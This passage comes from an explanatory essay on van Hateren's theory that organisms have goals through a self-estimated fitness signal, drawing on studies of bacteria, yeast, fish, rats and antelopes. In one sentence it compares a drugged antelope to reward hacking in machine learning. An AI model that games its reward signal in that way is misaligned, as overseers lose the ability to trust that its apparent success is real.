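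Woodlice raise a similar problem. They lose water easily, and they walk fast in dry air and slowly in damp air, so they collect in damp places without heading for them. If they walk three times as fast in the dry half of a box as in the damp half, about three quarters of them will be in the damp half at any moment. Van Hateren compares his own loop to ink spreading through water with warm and cold zones. The ink gathers in the cold zones because its particles leave them more slowly. Nobody thinks the ink has a goal of reaching cold water, so it is unclear why moving in the same statistical pattern would mean that a woodlouse has a goal.

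Dampness is a rough indication of how well a woodlouse is likely to do. A woodlouse walks slowly in damp air and fast in dry air. If it did the reverse, it would soon dry out, so its survival depends partly on how well its response matches its needs. Ink differs from the woodlouse because, although temperature affects how fast it spreads through water, it has no fitness that temperature could indicate.

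The woodlouse then seems to have a goal because of a single simple response, and many people will think that isn't enough. Van Hateren could reply that f_est is supposed to combine information from much of the organism and affect variability throughout it, whereas the woodlouse's response links one condition to one behaviour. He doesn't say how much an estimate must combine, and any cut-off would be arbitrary. It seems better to accept that goals come in degrees and that this response gives the woodlouse a goal only to a very small degree.

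### Why should randomness matter?

Van Hateren bases a thirsty antelope's goal on controlled randomness rather than on its walk to a waterhole. This seems backwards, because an antelope that walks straight to the water looks more goal-directed than one that wanders about.

One of his reasons is that randomness gives the organism some freedom. If its parts fully determine a response, he argues, the organism contributes nothing, whereas in the loop the organism influences its own course without fixing it. This argument relies on the doubtful premise about extra causal power. It is also hard to see why a random event inside the antelope would be more the antelope's own doing than a reliable habit.

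Van Hateren's theory of biological function offers a better answer. He proposes that a trait has a function, in his strong sense, if and only if the process that produces f_est monitors how well the trait works. A heart has the function of pumping blood because good circulation raises f_est. A malformed heart keeps that function because the organism still registers how badly the heart pumps.

Similarly, if the antelope walks to the waterhole and finds it dry, its f_est stays low and it starts to behave differently. The walk serves a goal because something in the antelope registers whether walking works and makes it behave differently if it doesn't. A thermostat, by contrast, keeps sending the signal to switch on the heater even when the heater is broken.

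This is a real difference between the antelope and the thermostat, but it no longer depends on randomness. An animal that responded to failure by working through a fixed list of alternatives would also monitor its success and change course. Organisms might need random variation for when the list runs out, but that doesn't explain why only random variation could give them goals.

### What is the goal?

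Van Hateren's papers differ on what the organism's goal is. In *Active causation*, he says the loop makes high fitness a genuine goal. In *A Unifying Theory of Biological Function*, he says that the true goal is a high f_est and that high fitness is only an "as if" goal, because f_est, unlike fitness, acts inside the organism. He also describes food and mates as sub-goals.

These answers conflict when an organism makes a mistake. DiFrisco and Gawne (2024) mention in *Biological agency* that some insects lay their eggs on glass panes or car bonnets, apparently mistaking them for water. Suppose that a shiny surface raises such an insect's f_est. The insect has then succeeded if its goal is a high estimate, but failed if its goal is high fitness, or water. Surely it has failed, since the eggs will die.

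The high-estimate answer also implies that an animal could achieve its goal by raising f_est directly. A drug that made a starving antelope's body register plenty of food would give the antelope exactly what it was after. Machine-learning researchers call a similar problem in artificial systems reward hacking. Van Hateren replies that selection or learning eventually removes harmful goals, which explains why such cases might be rare but doesn't determine what the drugged antelope's goal is.

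Treating high fitness as the goal gives the right answer about the insect, but it is too general to describe what a particular animal is doing. Two antelopes with the same fitness may be pursuing different things if one is thirsty and the other is looking for a mate. In *Consciousness results when communication modifies the form of self-estimated fitness* (2014), van Hateren uses the term *intrinsic meaning* for the specific form of an organism's f_est, because that form reflects which conditions the organism treats as important for its fitness. This suggests that the thirsty antelope's goal is water, because the low component of its f_est is about water. The level of f_est drives the behaviour, and what its components are about determines the goal. Likewise, a shopper who goes out because she is hungry has food as her goal, and she does not achieve it if she merely stops feeling hungry.

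Even this answer leaves some cases open. Okasha discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, in which plankton move up and down each day in response to light. Wright says their goal is to keep the light around them fairly constant, which experimenters can check with artificial lamps. The plankton benefit from something that goes along with the light level, probably safety from predators. If a component of their f_est responds to light because light indicates danger, it could be about light, as their behaviour under a lamp suggests, or about safety, as the history of selection suggests.

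### Three sceptical views

The philosopher Daniel Dennett would reject the choice between a real goal and a useful description. In his terms, we take the *intentional stance* when we treat something as having beliefs and desires and predict that it will act on them. If we know that an antelope wants water and remembers where a waterhole is, we can predict roughly where it will go without knowing anything about its nerves. If such predictions keep succeeding, we are justified in saying that the antelope has the goal. As Okasha explains, Dennett thinks that no sharp line separates genuine from "as if" cases, even in humans. He still doesn't consider the antelope's goal a fiction, because the pattern that makes the predictions succeed is real.

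Explanations in terms of goals also have practical advantages. Bourrat and Barron (2026) point out in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* that such explanations can be shorter than step-by-step ones, need less computation, and suggest hypotheses about how something works.

Describing an organism as having a goal can mislead. Portia spiders take detours that put their prey out of sight, as though they had planned the route. Okasha describes experiments which found that the spider follows a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of view. Someone who thought it had a plan would predict its route correctly in many places but go wrong where the lines led elsewhere. Dennett can treat this as an ordinary failed prediction. Van Hateren can add that prediction alone doesn't explain *why* the intentional stance works for an animal, whereas an internal estimate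 of fitness might. Dennett could accept that explanation too, so they mostly disagree about what it takes for a goal to be real.

Okasha thinks that the answer depends on which kind of goal talk is at issue. He distinguishes three uses in biology.

| What biologists describe | Example | Is the goal talk literally true? |
|---|---|---|
| Processes that reliably reach an endpoint | A tadpole develops into a frog | Doubtful, unless such processes share an inner representation of the endpoint |
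| Behaviour that comes from states like beliefs and desires | A rat stops pressing a lever when it no longer values the food | Probably, for some animals |
| Traits that evolved because they raised fitness | Worker honeybees eat other workers' eggs because they "want" the queen's offspring to survive | No, but the metaphor captures something real |

Okasha suspects that people may group reliable processes together only because they all remind us of someone pursuing an aim. A tadpole's growth and a salmon's migration have very different mechanisms. On van Hateren's theory, salmon and bacteria would have something in common, but not every reliable process inside them would be a goal. The theory also differs from Okasha's suggestion, because f_est indicates how well things are going and need not represent any particular endpoint.

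Okasha argues that the evolutionary metaphor works because most of an organism's traits contribute to the same end. He calls this *unity of purpose*, and it sometimes breaks down. An ant infected with a liver fluke forages normally but climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it and help the fluke complete its life cycle. Okasha concludes that biologists would misunderstand the ant if they treated it as a fully unified agent.

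If the ant has an f_est, the fluke could control the ant in at least two ways. It might drive the ant's muscles without affecting f_est, in which case climbing is not one of the ant's goals. Or it might make reaching the top of the grass raise f_est, in which case the fluke has given the ant a harmful goal. Okasha's evolutionary metaphor treats these cases alike, since the climb lowers the ant's fitness in both.

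DiFrisco and Gawne are more hostile to the idea that all organisms have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. In their view, the apparent goals of yeast and ferns are just adaptations, and only some animals with complex nervous systems have goals in the psychological sense, so "biological agency" has nothing left to explain. Saying that a body has the goal of healing a wound doesn't predict when healing will fail or explain why a tumour sometimes forms instead, but studying the signals between cells might. They add that no experiment can show the whole organism causing something, because no one can alter the whole without altering its parts.

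The science writer Philip Ball replies in *A response to 'Biological agency'* that agency, like melting, is a phenomenon to explain, not a rival to mechanisms. Hunger evolved because it was useful, but we can know this without knowing how hunger works or what a hungry animal will do. Ball is right that an evolutionary origin leaves these questions open. DiFrisco and Gawne can answer that physiologists already study them without mentioning agency, so the word has to lead physiologists to an experiment they wouldn't otherwise have tried.

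### An experiment that could separate them

Van Hateren's theory does suggest such an experiment. It proposes a mechanism and explains how that mechanism arose by natural selection. Much of DiFrisco and Gawne's criticism therefore doesn't apply to it. They ask for a detectable feature of the organism, other than the outcome of its behaviour, that biologists could tie a goal to, and an f_est would be such a feature.

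Experimenters could give starving bacteria a harmless molecule that fits their glucose receptors but provides no food. If the receptors contribute to an overall f_est, the bacteria should become less variable even in traits unrelated to feeding, although their real prospects are no better. Experimenters could also lower the bacteria's fitness in a way the bacteria can't detect, which should leave their variability unchanged. A poison that damaged DNA repair would be unsuitable for this second test because it would increase mutation with or without an f_est.

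Experimenters could cut the connection between the suspected estimate and variability, leave the bacteria's other responses intact, and compare the altered population with an unaltered one in a changing environment. If the altered bacteria do worse, the estimate was guiding their variability in a way that helped them. If each trait instead responds only to its own trigger, the bacteria have many separate controls and no overall estimate, and their supposed goal of high fitness is only apparent. Van Hateren expects quantitative tests to be feasible only in very simple organisms, because experimenters would need to understand the whole organism as a system.

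A positive result would give DiFrisco and Gawne the kind of research programme they say is missing. Dennett could welcome it as an explanation of why the intentional stance works for bacteria. But the result would not show that the match between f_est and *f* has causal power beyond that of the parts, because van Hateren and his critics would both predict it. Okasha similarly points out that no experiment can tell genuine beliefs and desires from "as if" ones if the two look the same in every respect.

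## What evidence is there that organisms estimate their own fitness?

No one has yet observed a fitness estimate in any organism, and van Hateren accepts that he has no direct evidence for his conjecture. He thinks biologists would be very unlikely to find one by chance, because its only effect would be to increase or decrease the randomness of behaviour or heredity, and ordinary control would hide that effect.

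Parts of the theory can still be tested. It requires that organisms vary more when they are doing badly, and that a single overall estimate of their own fitness makes them do so. There is good evidence that many organisms vary more when they are doing badly, but much less evidence that such an estimate is the cause.

### Swimming bacteria and missed targets

The simplest example of variation that depends on success is how *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, swims. It runs fairly straight for a second or so, then tumbles on the spot and sets off in a nearly random direction. As it swims, it compares the concentration of certain chemicals with what it was a few seconds earlier. Heylighen (2026) notes in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that it changes direction whenever food is getting scarcer or poison more concentrated, until it is on a better course. If runs towards food last two seconds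 and runs away from it last one, a bacterium swimming at 20 micrometres per second ends up 20 micrometres closer to the food after one run of each kind, even though every tumble was random.

This run-and-tumble swimming is modulated variability in a cell with no brain. But the signal tracks only whether a few chemicals are increasing, not how well the bacterium is doing. A starving bacterium in a slowly improving place will tumble less than a well-fed one leaving a rich patch. If tumbling depended on overall fitness, the starving bacterium would tumble more.

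People also move more variably when they are doing badly. In *Reward-Dependent Modulation of Movement Variability*, Pekny, Izawa and Shadmehr (2015) had volunteers make reaching movements and told them only whether each reach had succeeded. The reaches became more variable as rewards became rarer, and the largest changes came straight after a failure. People with Parkinson's disease, which impairs a group of deep brain structures called the basal ganglia, varied about as much as other people after a success but increased their variability less after failures. This suggests that the brain has a mechanism for raising variability, and that failure doesn't simply make people clumsy. Rats behave similarly. When the psychologist J. J. Antonitis (1951) stopped rewarding rats for poking their noses into a long slot, they poked at more scattered places along it.

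The signal in these experiments is a *success estimate*, meaning any internal signal of how well things are going by some standard. Here the standard was success at one task. Missing a target in a laboratory hardly changes anyone's chances of surviving or having children, so the volunteers may have had no broader estimate.

### Mutation under stress

Stress-induced mutation is the best-known candidate for a goal loop that acts on heredity. In 1988, John Cairns and colleagues studied *E. coli* that could not use lactose and found that mutations restoring this ability were more common when lactose was present. They suggested that lactose directly caused the useful mutations. *Is evolution Darwinian or/and Lamarckian?* recounts how later work, some of it by Cairns himself, showed that it did not. *L-Alanine Prototrophic Suppressors Emerge from L-Alanine Auxotroph through Stress-Induced Mutagenesis*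 describes the replacement explanation, that some stressed cells temporarily mutate faster across the whole genome. This fits the goal loop better than Cairns's original idea because stress changes the mutation rate without directing the mutations.

More than 80% of 787 natural strains of *E. coli* from around the world show stress-induced mutation in the laboratory, according to *Stress-Induced Mutagenesis, Gambler Cells, and Stealth Targeting Antibiotic-Induced Evolution*. Biologists disagree about whether this response evolved because it helps bacteria adapt or is only a side effect of damage.

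Those who think stress-induced mutagenesis is an adaptation point out that a strain's tendency to mutate under stress is related to where it lives, which suggests that selection has shaped it. Selection could plausibly favor it because, as *Stress-induced mutagenesis* explains, a mechanism that raises the mutation rate only during stress doesn't burden a well-adapted population. Most of the extra mutations are neutral or harmful, but that doesn't count against van Hateren's theory, since his loop would also produce mostly useless variants.

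*Adaptation delay causes a burst of mutations in bacteria* (Lagage, Chen and Uphoff, 2022) provides the best evidence for a side effect. The researchers kept single *E. coli* cells in tiny channels and supplied them with a constant dose of hydrogen peroxide, which damages DNA. A fluorescent protein marked each mismatch, a copying error that turns into a mutation about 1% of the time. Before the peroxide, the cells averaged 0.0029 mismatches per minute, or about one every six hours. The rate peaked at 0.021 per minute four and a half minutes after the peroxide arrived. The peroxide kept flowing, but the burst lasted only about 12 minutes because by then the cells had made enzymes that break it down. Cells that had already been exposed to peroxide showed no burst, and neither did cells that made the enzymes all the time.

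These cells mutated more because their protection came late. Peroxide both lowered their fitness and damaged their DNA, so mutation could increase without the cell detecting the drop in fitness. Lagage and colleagues think that such a burst of mutation may help some populations survive an otherwise lethal dose, but that benefit would not by itself make it part of a goal loop.

The peroxide result covers only one kind of stress. Some stress-induced mutation depends on the general stress response, a change in gene activity that several kinds of trouble, including starvation, can set off. In wild *E. coli*, most of the differences between genomes resemble the mutations that arise this way. The general stress response is closer to what van Hateren needs, because many different problems raise the mutation rate through one signal. It may still work more like an alarm than an estimate. If it switches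 on only at a certain level of stress, it would not distinguish a mild improvement in fitness from a mild decline.

### Cells that settle when they are doing well

The closest laboratory match to a goal loop within one lifetime is an experiment on a genetic switch. In *Adaptive Response of a Gene Network to Environmental Changes*, Kashiwagi, Urabe and colleagues (2006) gave *E. coli* two artificial groups of genes that suppress each other. One group makes a green fluorescent protein and an enzyme that produces the nutrient glutamine. The other makes a red fluorescent protein and an enzyme that lets the cell survive the drug trimethoprim. A cell can settle into a green or red state, but the researchers gave it no signalling pathway to indicate which one it needs.

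They started with cells that made little of either enzyme. The cells turned green in a medium without glutamine and red in a medium with trimethoprim. In a control medium that required neither enzyme, but contained a drug that slowed growth and so made the switch work, some cells turned green and others turned red.

Most of the early shift toward green must have come from cells changing state rather than from green cells outgrowing the others. Between half an hour and two hours after the move to the glutamine-free medium, the greener part of the population gained about 15 million cells per litre while the rest lost about 12 million, so the total hardly rose. Growth contributed later, and Kashiwagi and colleagues could not say how much of the whole effect was due to each process.

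To check whether *E. coli* had a hidden pathway connecting a shortage of glutamine to the green group, they also swapped the two enzyme genes and left the rest of the switch unchanged. The cells now went to the opposite state in each medium, so they had been ending up in whichever state produced the useful enzyme.

Kashiwagi and colleagues explain this with a model of the form

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = f(m, A) + \eta$$

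where *m* is the amount of each gene's product, *A* is the cell's overall activity, *f* is the switch's regular pull towards one of its states (not fitness here), and η is random noise. The pull gets stronger as activity rises, while the noise stays about the same. Suppose the noise has a typical size of 1. If the pull is 10 in the useful state, the noise rarely dislodges the cell. If it is 1 in the useless state, the noise soon does, and the cell wanders until it happens to reach the useful state. This is called *attractor selection*, since an attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into.

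Cell activity plays the role of f_est in this model, but it is the cell's own metabolism rather than a separate estimate, and it steadies the switch directly. Van Hateren says that fitness and an estimate of it are as different as the weather and a weather simulation. The switch was also artificial, and Kashiwagi and colleagues left the question of whether natural gene networks behave this way to later work.

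Natural genes do at least show the right pattern of noise. Urchueguía, Galbusera and colleagues (2021), in *Genome-wide gene expression noise in Escherichia coli is condition-dependent*, measured the activity of 1,810 promoters, the stretches of DNA that control when genes are active, in eight conditions. Cells with the same genes always differ somewhat in how active each gene is. The minimum size of these differences fell almost linearly as the growth rate rose. Above this shared minimum, promoters behaved very differently from one another, and much of that variation came from noise in the proteins that regulate them.

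De Groot, Tjalma and colleagues argue in *Effective bet-hedging through growth rate dependent stability* that cells would benefit from switching state less often when they grow faster. In one of their examples, a cell can be in any of three states, and each environment allows growth in only one of them. The environment changes every 10 units of time. If every cell has to switch at the same rate, the best rate is 0.13 per unit of time, so a cell in the wrong state waits 7.7 units on average before trying another. If cells can switch ten times as fast in the wrong state as in the right one, the best rates are 2.6 in the wrong state and 0.26 in the right one. A cell in the wrong state then waits about 0.4 units on average.

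This is very close to van Hateren's result, but de Groot and colleagues get it without an internal estimate, because slow growth itself makes cells noisier. In computer simulations of another two-gene switch, however, cells that had stopped growing were the most stable, and fast growth raised the rate of switching by up to a million times. The effect of growth therefore seems to depend on how the switch works.

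### A signal of overall health

Growth rate affects the whole cell, so it could serve as a single estimate of fitness. Julou, Gervais and colleagues (2025), in *Growth rate controls the sensitivity of gene regulatory circuits*, found that slow-growing *E. coli* respond to weaker chemical signals. When different nutrients changed the growth rate, the amount of signal needed to switch on the genes for using lactose rose with the square of that rate, so cells growing twice as fast needed four times as much signal. When a drug slowed growth by interfering with protein production, the amount needed stayed the same. The cells' response therefore depended on why growth was slow, which would not happen if they used growth rate as an all-purpose measure of success.

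Yeast may have a more general signal. Freddolino, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic tuning of gene expression enables cellular adaptation*, engineered yeast whose growth depended on a gene called URA3. They put the gene under an artificial promoter with no recognisable sites for the proteins that regulate genes. On plates where the cells needed a lot of the gene's product, nothing grew for days. Then about one cell in a thousand began to form a colony, with URA3 much more active than before. The increase wore off when the cells no longer needed it, and new mutations near the gene could not explain it in seven of the eight cases the team sequenced. The activity of a second gene with the same promoter did not increase as much, so the cells weren't just making more of everything.

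Freddolino and colleagues propose that each gene searches for a useful level of activity by the rule

$$\Delta E_t = k\,\operatorname{sgn}(\Delta F_t\, \Delta E_{t-1}) + \eta$$

Here *E* is the gene's activity, *F* is the health of the whole cell, *k* is the step size, η is noise, and sgn is the sign of what follows. If a gene has just become more active and the cell's health has improved, the gene becomes more active still, but if the cell's health has worsened, the gene becomes less active. They suggest that the mTOR pathway, which combines information about nutrients, energy and stress, could supply the health signal. Momen-Roknabadi, Oikonomou and Tavazoie report similar, reversible adaptation in human cells exposed to the cancer drug methotrexate (*Adaptation by stochastic tuning of gene expression in mammalian cells*).

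A signal of the whole cell's health that reached every gene would closely resemble f_est. However, the growth of a few colonies shows only that URA3 reached a useful level, and a more local signal might have produced that level. The proposed rule also differs from modulated variability, because changes in health affect the direction of the next step. If cells can search in this more efficient way, it is less clear why they would have evolved to rely on van Hateren's undirected version.

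### Fear, hunger and reproductive value

Animals have to compare dangers and benefits of very different kinds. In 1986, John McNamara and Alasdair Houston, and separately Marc Mangel and Colin Clark, published a way of doing this in terms of *reproductive value*, the number of offspring an animal can expect in the rest of its life given its present condition. In a simple version, the animal's best choice is the action *a* that gives

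$$V(x,t) = \max_a \; s_a\, V(x_a, t+1)$$

where *V* is reproductive value, *x* is the animal's condition at time *t*, *s* is its chance of surviving the action, and *x*ₐ is its condition afterwards. Suppose a well-fed bird can expect four more offspring and a hungry one two. Feeding in the open makes a hungry bird well fed but carries a 10% risk of death, so it is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 offspring, compared with 2 for hiding. For a bird that is already well fed, feeding is still worth 3.6 but hiding is worth 4. The hungry bird should feed and the well-fed one should hide.

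Such models show how food and danger can share a common currency, but the researcher does the calculation. *Decision-Making From the Animal Perspective* (2019) criticizes them for usually leaving out how an animal's nervous system arrives at the choice. Animals could not work out the consequences of every action or store an answer for every situation. Even for an artificial agent with a simple task, a complete table of responses could have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. Animals must therefore use a method that needs less computation and memory but usually gives similar answers.

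A group at the University of Bergen has studied whether simple emotions could do this. Giske, Eliassen and colleagues (2014), in *The emotion system promotes diversity and evolvability*, simulated fish that could swim up, swim down or stay where they were. What a fish perceived, such as food or light, contributed to its hunger or its fear through a response of strength

$$R = \frac{(P/y)^x}{1 + (P/y)^x}$$

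where *P* is the strength of the perception and the fish inherits *x* and *y*. If *P* is twice *y*, the response is 0.67 in a fish with *x* = 1 and 0.89 in one with *x* = 3. The stronger of the two states then took control. Hungry fish were drawn to food and avoided competitors, while frightened fish avoided light and sought company.

Giske and colleagues gave 10,000 simulated fish random genes and let them evolve for 20,000 generations. They ran this simulation 30 times in each of four settings. In the most realistic setting, the populations ended up with similar body sizes, depths and death rates, but they had different genes, and fish in some populations were afraid much more often than fish in others. Several ways of balancing fear against hunger had evolved, and none required a fish to calculate its reproductive value.

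The fish could compare fear with hunger because both were on the same scale, but it didn't add them up. A fish with a fear of 0.8 and a hunger of 0.7 acts frightened, and so does one with a fear of 0.3 and a hunger of 0.2, though the first is probably in much more trouble. A later version of the Bergen model also uses the strength of the winning state, which *Decision-Making From the Animal Perspective* calls arousal and treats as a common currency. Arousal measures how serious the animal's need is, but in the model it makes the animal ignore whatever is irrelevant to that need, whereas the goal loop would make the animal's behaviour more random.

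Animals differ in how far they combine such signals. In experiments by the biologist Manfred Milinski, starving sticklebacks that had seen the silhouette of a predatory bird chose to feed where they could still give some attention to danger, so hunger and fear must both have affected the decision. In the crab *Heterozius rotundifrons*, by contrast, one state seems to switch off the other.

### One value or many?

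Some cognitive scientists think the human brain values all its options on a single scale. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, defends this view, partly with brain-imaging studies. Activity in two regions, the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, rises with the expected value of things as different as food, money and attractive faces. This activity also predicts how people trade such goods against each other. A common scale would also save the brain a lot of work. Someone choosing among 20 kinds of goods would need 190 exchange rates to compare every pair, but only 20 values on a shared scale.

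The neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv object that an agent can learn what to do without learning what its options are worth. Some learning algorithms give each action a probability and raise or lower it according to the rewards that follow. An agent that learned to play rock, paper, scissors this way would choose each a third of the time, and those probabilities don't measure how good each choice is. Sripada replies that the rewards driving the learning are already on a common scale, even if the agent doesn't consult that scale when it acts. This is a good reply, though it means that value may be used only during learning and not at the moment of choice. Sripada accepts that the view would be false in any area where people turned out to choose by fixed rules, or by ranking options without registering how much better one is than another.

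Even if Sripada is right, a common scale for options isn't an estimate of fitness. A shopper who values bread more than soap can choose between them without registering how she herself is doing. What she values may also differ greatly from what would help her survive or have children.

Heylighen takes the opposite view, that organisms in general never add up their internal stand-ins for natural selection into a single value. He follows the psychologist Donald Campbell, who called these stand-ins *vicarious selectors*. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison can kill it. Later selectors build on earlier ones, so an animal that has learned that thorns hurt can avoid a thorny bush before it feels any pain. According to Heylighen, the selectors form a nested hierarchy, and each deals with its own part of the problem on its own timescale.

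In support, Heylighen argues that so many variables interact in the real world that no physical system could compute a complete measure of value. That seems right, but van Hateren needs only a rough summary, which the argument doesn't rule out. Van Hateren's f_est also has separate parts, so the disagreement is about whether those parts are ever combined.

An observer can always combine an animal's separate states, such as hunger and fear, into a single score. Suppose an antelope's hunger controls how much it varies its diet, and its fear controls how much it varies its resting places. Someone could calculate a score from its hunger and fear that tracked its fitness well, but nothing in the antelope would use that score.

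The signals form an estimate only if they combine inside the animal, so that an improvement in one can make up for a decline in another. If the antelope has a 0.9 chance of finding enough food this season and a 0.5 chance of escaping predators, its chance of surviving is 0.45. If the grass gets worse and some lions leave, the first two chances might become 0.6 and 0.75, and its chance of surviving would still be 0.45. The behavior of an antelope with a single accurate estimate would be no more variable overall than before, whereas an antelope with separate signals would vary its diet more and its resting places less.

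Signals can also combine without a special circuit. A bacterium grows more slowly if it lacks any essential nutrient, so its growth rate reflects many conditions at once. If slow growth also makes its gene expression noisier, then a rough summary of its condition controls its variability. But a fitness estimate has to weight each condition by its effect on survival and reproduction, and growth rate is sometimes badly wrong by that standard. For example, some bacteria survive antibiotics because they have almost stopped growing, while their fast-growing relatives die. Growth rate is therefore the best existing candidate for f_est in bacteria, but it is a poor estimate when survival and growth conflict.

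### How the goal loop could turn out to be absent

Experimenters would have to find f_est before they could cut its connection to variability. But they could look for the loop without finding f_est, by changing two conditions that offset each other, like the grass and the lions. They would start with bacteria in slightly salty water with plenty of sugar and reduce the sugar until the bacteria did clearly worse. Then they would remove enough salt to bring survival and reproduction back to their original levels. At each stage they would count DNA mismatches and measure random variation in hundreds of genes that respond to neither sugar nor salt, using fluorescent reporters like those of Urchueguía and colleagues.

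If the bacteria estimate their overall fitness, variation in the unrelated genes should rise when sugar runs short and fall again when the salt is removed. If they have only separate controls, variation in the unrelated genes should not change, and genes connected with sugar should stay more variable even after overall fitness has recovered.

Growth alone could still explain a rise and fall. The experimenters would repeat the test with a danger that the bacteria can detect but that doesn't damage DNA, adjusting the food supply to keep growth constant. If variability then stayed the same while the chance of survival fell, the bacteria would have no estimate broader than their growth rate.

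A negative result would count against the theory only if the experiment could have detected a fairly small effect, because a real loop might be much weaker than the one in van Hateren's simulations. He could also reply that f_est controls traits that no one measured, though this would become less convincing as more traits were measured. He conjectures that all living organisms have such an estimate, so a clear negative result in one species would refute that conjecture, even if other species have one.

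## What do planning and simulation add?

The goal loop finds good behaviour by trial and error, which can be fatal for an antelope. An animal that could simulate an action before trying it would avoid many fatal mistakes. *Planning* means using an internal model to work out the likely results of several actions before choosing one. Van Hateren added planning in the third version of his model and calls the resulting behaviour "purposeful rather than just goal-directed".

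In most organisms, he says, the loop produces only an implicit drive towards whatever end-points give high fitness. An animal that simulates its options can choose an end-point in advance, such as being at the river by evening, and then act to reach it.

### A goal loop inside the head

The simulated animal holds many plans at once. Each plan is a number $m$ on the same scale as behaviour, and its score, $f_M$, is the fitness the animal estimates it would have if it behaved that way. The score sets how much the plan changes from one moment to the next, by the same rule as for behaviour: $\lambda_M = 0.9/(f_M + 0.1)$.

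In the earlier example, an animal's inherited weight is 50, the best weight is 56, and the population is at half its environment's capacity. A plan to gain 6 has an estimated fitness of 1.82 and typically shifts by 0.47. A plan to lose 4 has an estimated fitness of 0.25 and typically shifts by 2.6. Because plans with lower estimated fitness shift more, the plans collect around a gain of 6.

Behaviour follows the plans after a delay. A plan typically lasts a quarter as long as a behaviour. In each time step the mix of behaviours moves about 22% of the way towards the current mix of plans, so a bad plan can disappear before it has much effect on what the animal does.

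Van Hateren again ran 100 contests and compared the populations after 20 and 40 lifetimes. Populations whose estimates controlled the variability of their plans outperformed populations whose plans varied at a fixed rate. He also repeated his probability-ratio test on sequences of planned behaviour, and the ratios again became very high.

Both populations in each contest planned, so these results provide little evidence about how much planning itself helps compared with acting straight away. The animals also look ahead only in a limited sense, because they score each plan against the present state of the environment. They work out what would be best now, but not what one action would make possible later.

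Van Hateren also thinks planning is not enough for a genuine goal. He discusses "two-stage" theories of free will, which go back at least to William James, in which a random process generates options and a deterministic one selects among them. He says these theories leave out intrinsic meaning because no fitness estimate controls the randomness. By that standard, an antelope that always considered five routes and took the one with the best simulated outcome would have no genuine goal, which is hard to believe. If a route failed in the simulation and the antelope chose another, it would be monitoring its own success, which seemed to be what mattered about the walk to the waterhole.

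### Internal models

The idea that animals carry models of the world is older than van Hateren's theory. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that we think by translating an outside situation into internal symbols, operating on them, and translating the result back into action. The model does not have to look like what it models. Kelvin's tide predictor was a machine of pulleys, but its output rose and fell as the tide would.

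Dennett later classified creatures by how they test their options. A *Darwinian* creature has fixed behaviour, and natural selection eliminates the creatures whose behaviour fails. A *Skinnerian* creature tries various actions and repeats the rewarded ones. A *Popperian* creature, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, tests actions on an internal model and discards the bad ones before trying them. Popper remarked that this lets our hypotheses die in our place. A *Gregorian* creature also borrows tools for thinking, such as words, from its culture. Van Hateren's three models, which cover mutation, behaviour and plans, resemble the first three types, except that a fitness estimate controls the variation in each.

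An animal could be Popperian without calculating its fitness. *Decision-Making From the Animal Perspective* suggests that it could reuse the circuits that already control its behaviour. When it saw a berry, it would run its feeding circuit without eating, predict how hungry it would be afterwards, and do the same for the other foods in view. It would then eat whichever food it predicted would reduce its hunger most. Because it would be comparing its own expected states, its choices would be good for its fitness only to the extent that hunger is a good guide to fitness.

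### Crossing a dry plain

Planning matters most when an agent has to pass through a worse situation to reach a better one. Suppose an antelope lives by a shrinking pool, where each day is worth 1 to it. A river lies beyond a plain that takes two days to cross. Each day on the plain is worth 0.4, and each day at the river is worth 2.

Three antelopes face this choice. The first follows its local signal, so it moves only if the next place is better than its current one. The second has a goal loop but no map. Each day it moves on with a probability of 0.5 divided by the value of its current place, capped at 1, and on the plain it is equally likely to go forwards or back. The third knows the area and plans.

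| Antelope | What happens | Long-run average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the local signal | Never leaves the pool | 1 |
| Goal loop | Reaches the river after 12 days on average, but later wanders off again | 1.16 |
| Planner | Reaches the river on day 3 and stays | 2 |

The planner chooses well only if it looks far enough ahead. Over three days, staying is worth 3 and leaving is worth 0.4 + 0.4 + 2 = 2.8, so a planner with a three-day horizon stays at the pool. Over four days, staying is worth 4 and leaving is worth 4.8, so a planner with a four-day horizon leaves. The planner also needs an accurate map. If the river has dried up, the planner will have left a fair pool for nothing, whereas the wandering antelope never relied on the river.

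In *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, Watson (2023) treats behaviour as goal-directed when it accepts a worse state now to reach a better one later. He pictures a ball in a hollow, with a deeper hollow beyond a ridge. A ball with enough momentum may get over the ridge, and Watson gives it a very small amount of agency because its speed reflects the slope it has just come down. An agent with detailed knowledge of the landscape can climb in the direction that leads to lower ground. Between these two cases, goal-directedness is a matter of degree.

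Watson does not count getting over the ridge through random jolts, so the wandering antelope wouldn't qualify, although it does exactly what van Hateren's goal loop would make it do. Van Hateren could reply that the jolts carry information because they get larger when the antelope is doing badly. But this information is about the antelope's condition, not the river's location, so it would place the antelope low on Watson's scale at best.

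An antelope could also get across the plain without simulation. Suppose its signal reflected the next ten days and not just the present one. Setting out at once is worth 16.8 over ten days, and waiting a day first is worth 15.8. The signal would then be higher on the near side of the plain than at the pool, and an antelope that simply followed it would reach the river. Fitness is an expectation about the future, so a perfect f_est would already take the river into account. A real antelope relies on signals such as thirst, which gets worse on the plain. Evolution or learning can correct for this on a journey that antelopes have made many times, but on a new journey the antelope has to work out whether crossing is worthwhile.

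### Outcome devaluation

Planning and a well-trained habit can both lead an animal to take the same good route, so watching the animal doesn't reveal which it used. Psychologists separate the two with *outcome devaluation*, making a food unattractive after the animal has learned how to get it.

*Inhibition of vascular adhesion protein 1 protects dopamine neurons* describes a typical procedure. Rats first learned to press a lever for sugar solution. On each of the next three days, they could drink the solution freely for 30 minutes. Half then received an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, and the other half received a harmless salt solution. The rats then had two ten-minute tests with the lever present but no sugar.

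The test has to leave out the sugar, because otherwise a rat could learn during the test that pressing the lever now leads to a nasty taste. Without the sugar, the rat never experiences that sequence, so it can press less only by combining two things it learned separately, that the lever brings sugar and that the sugar is now bad.

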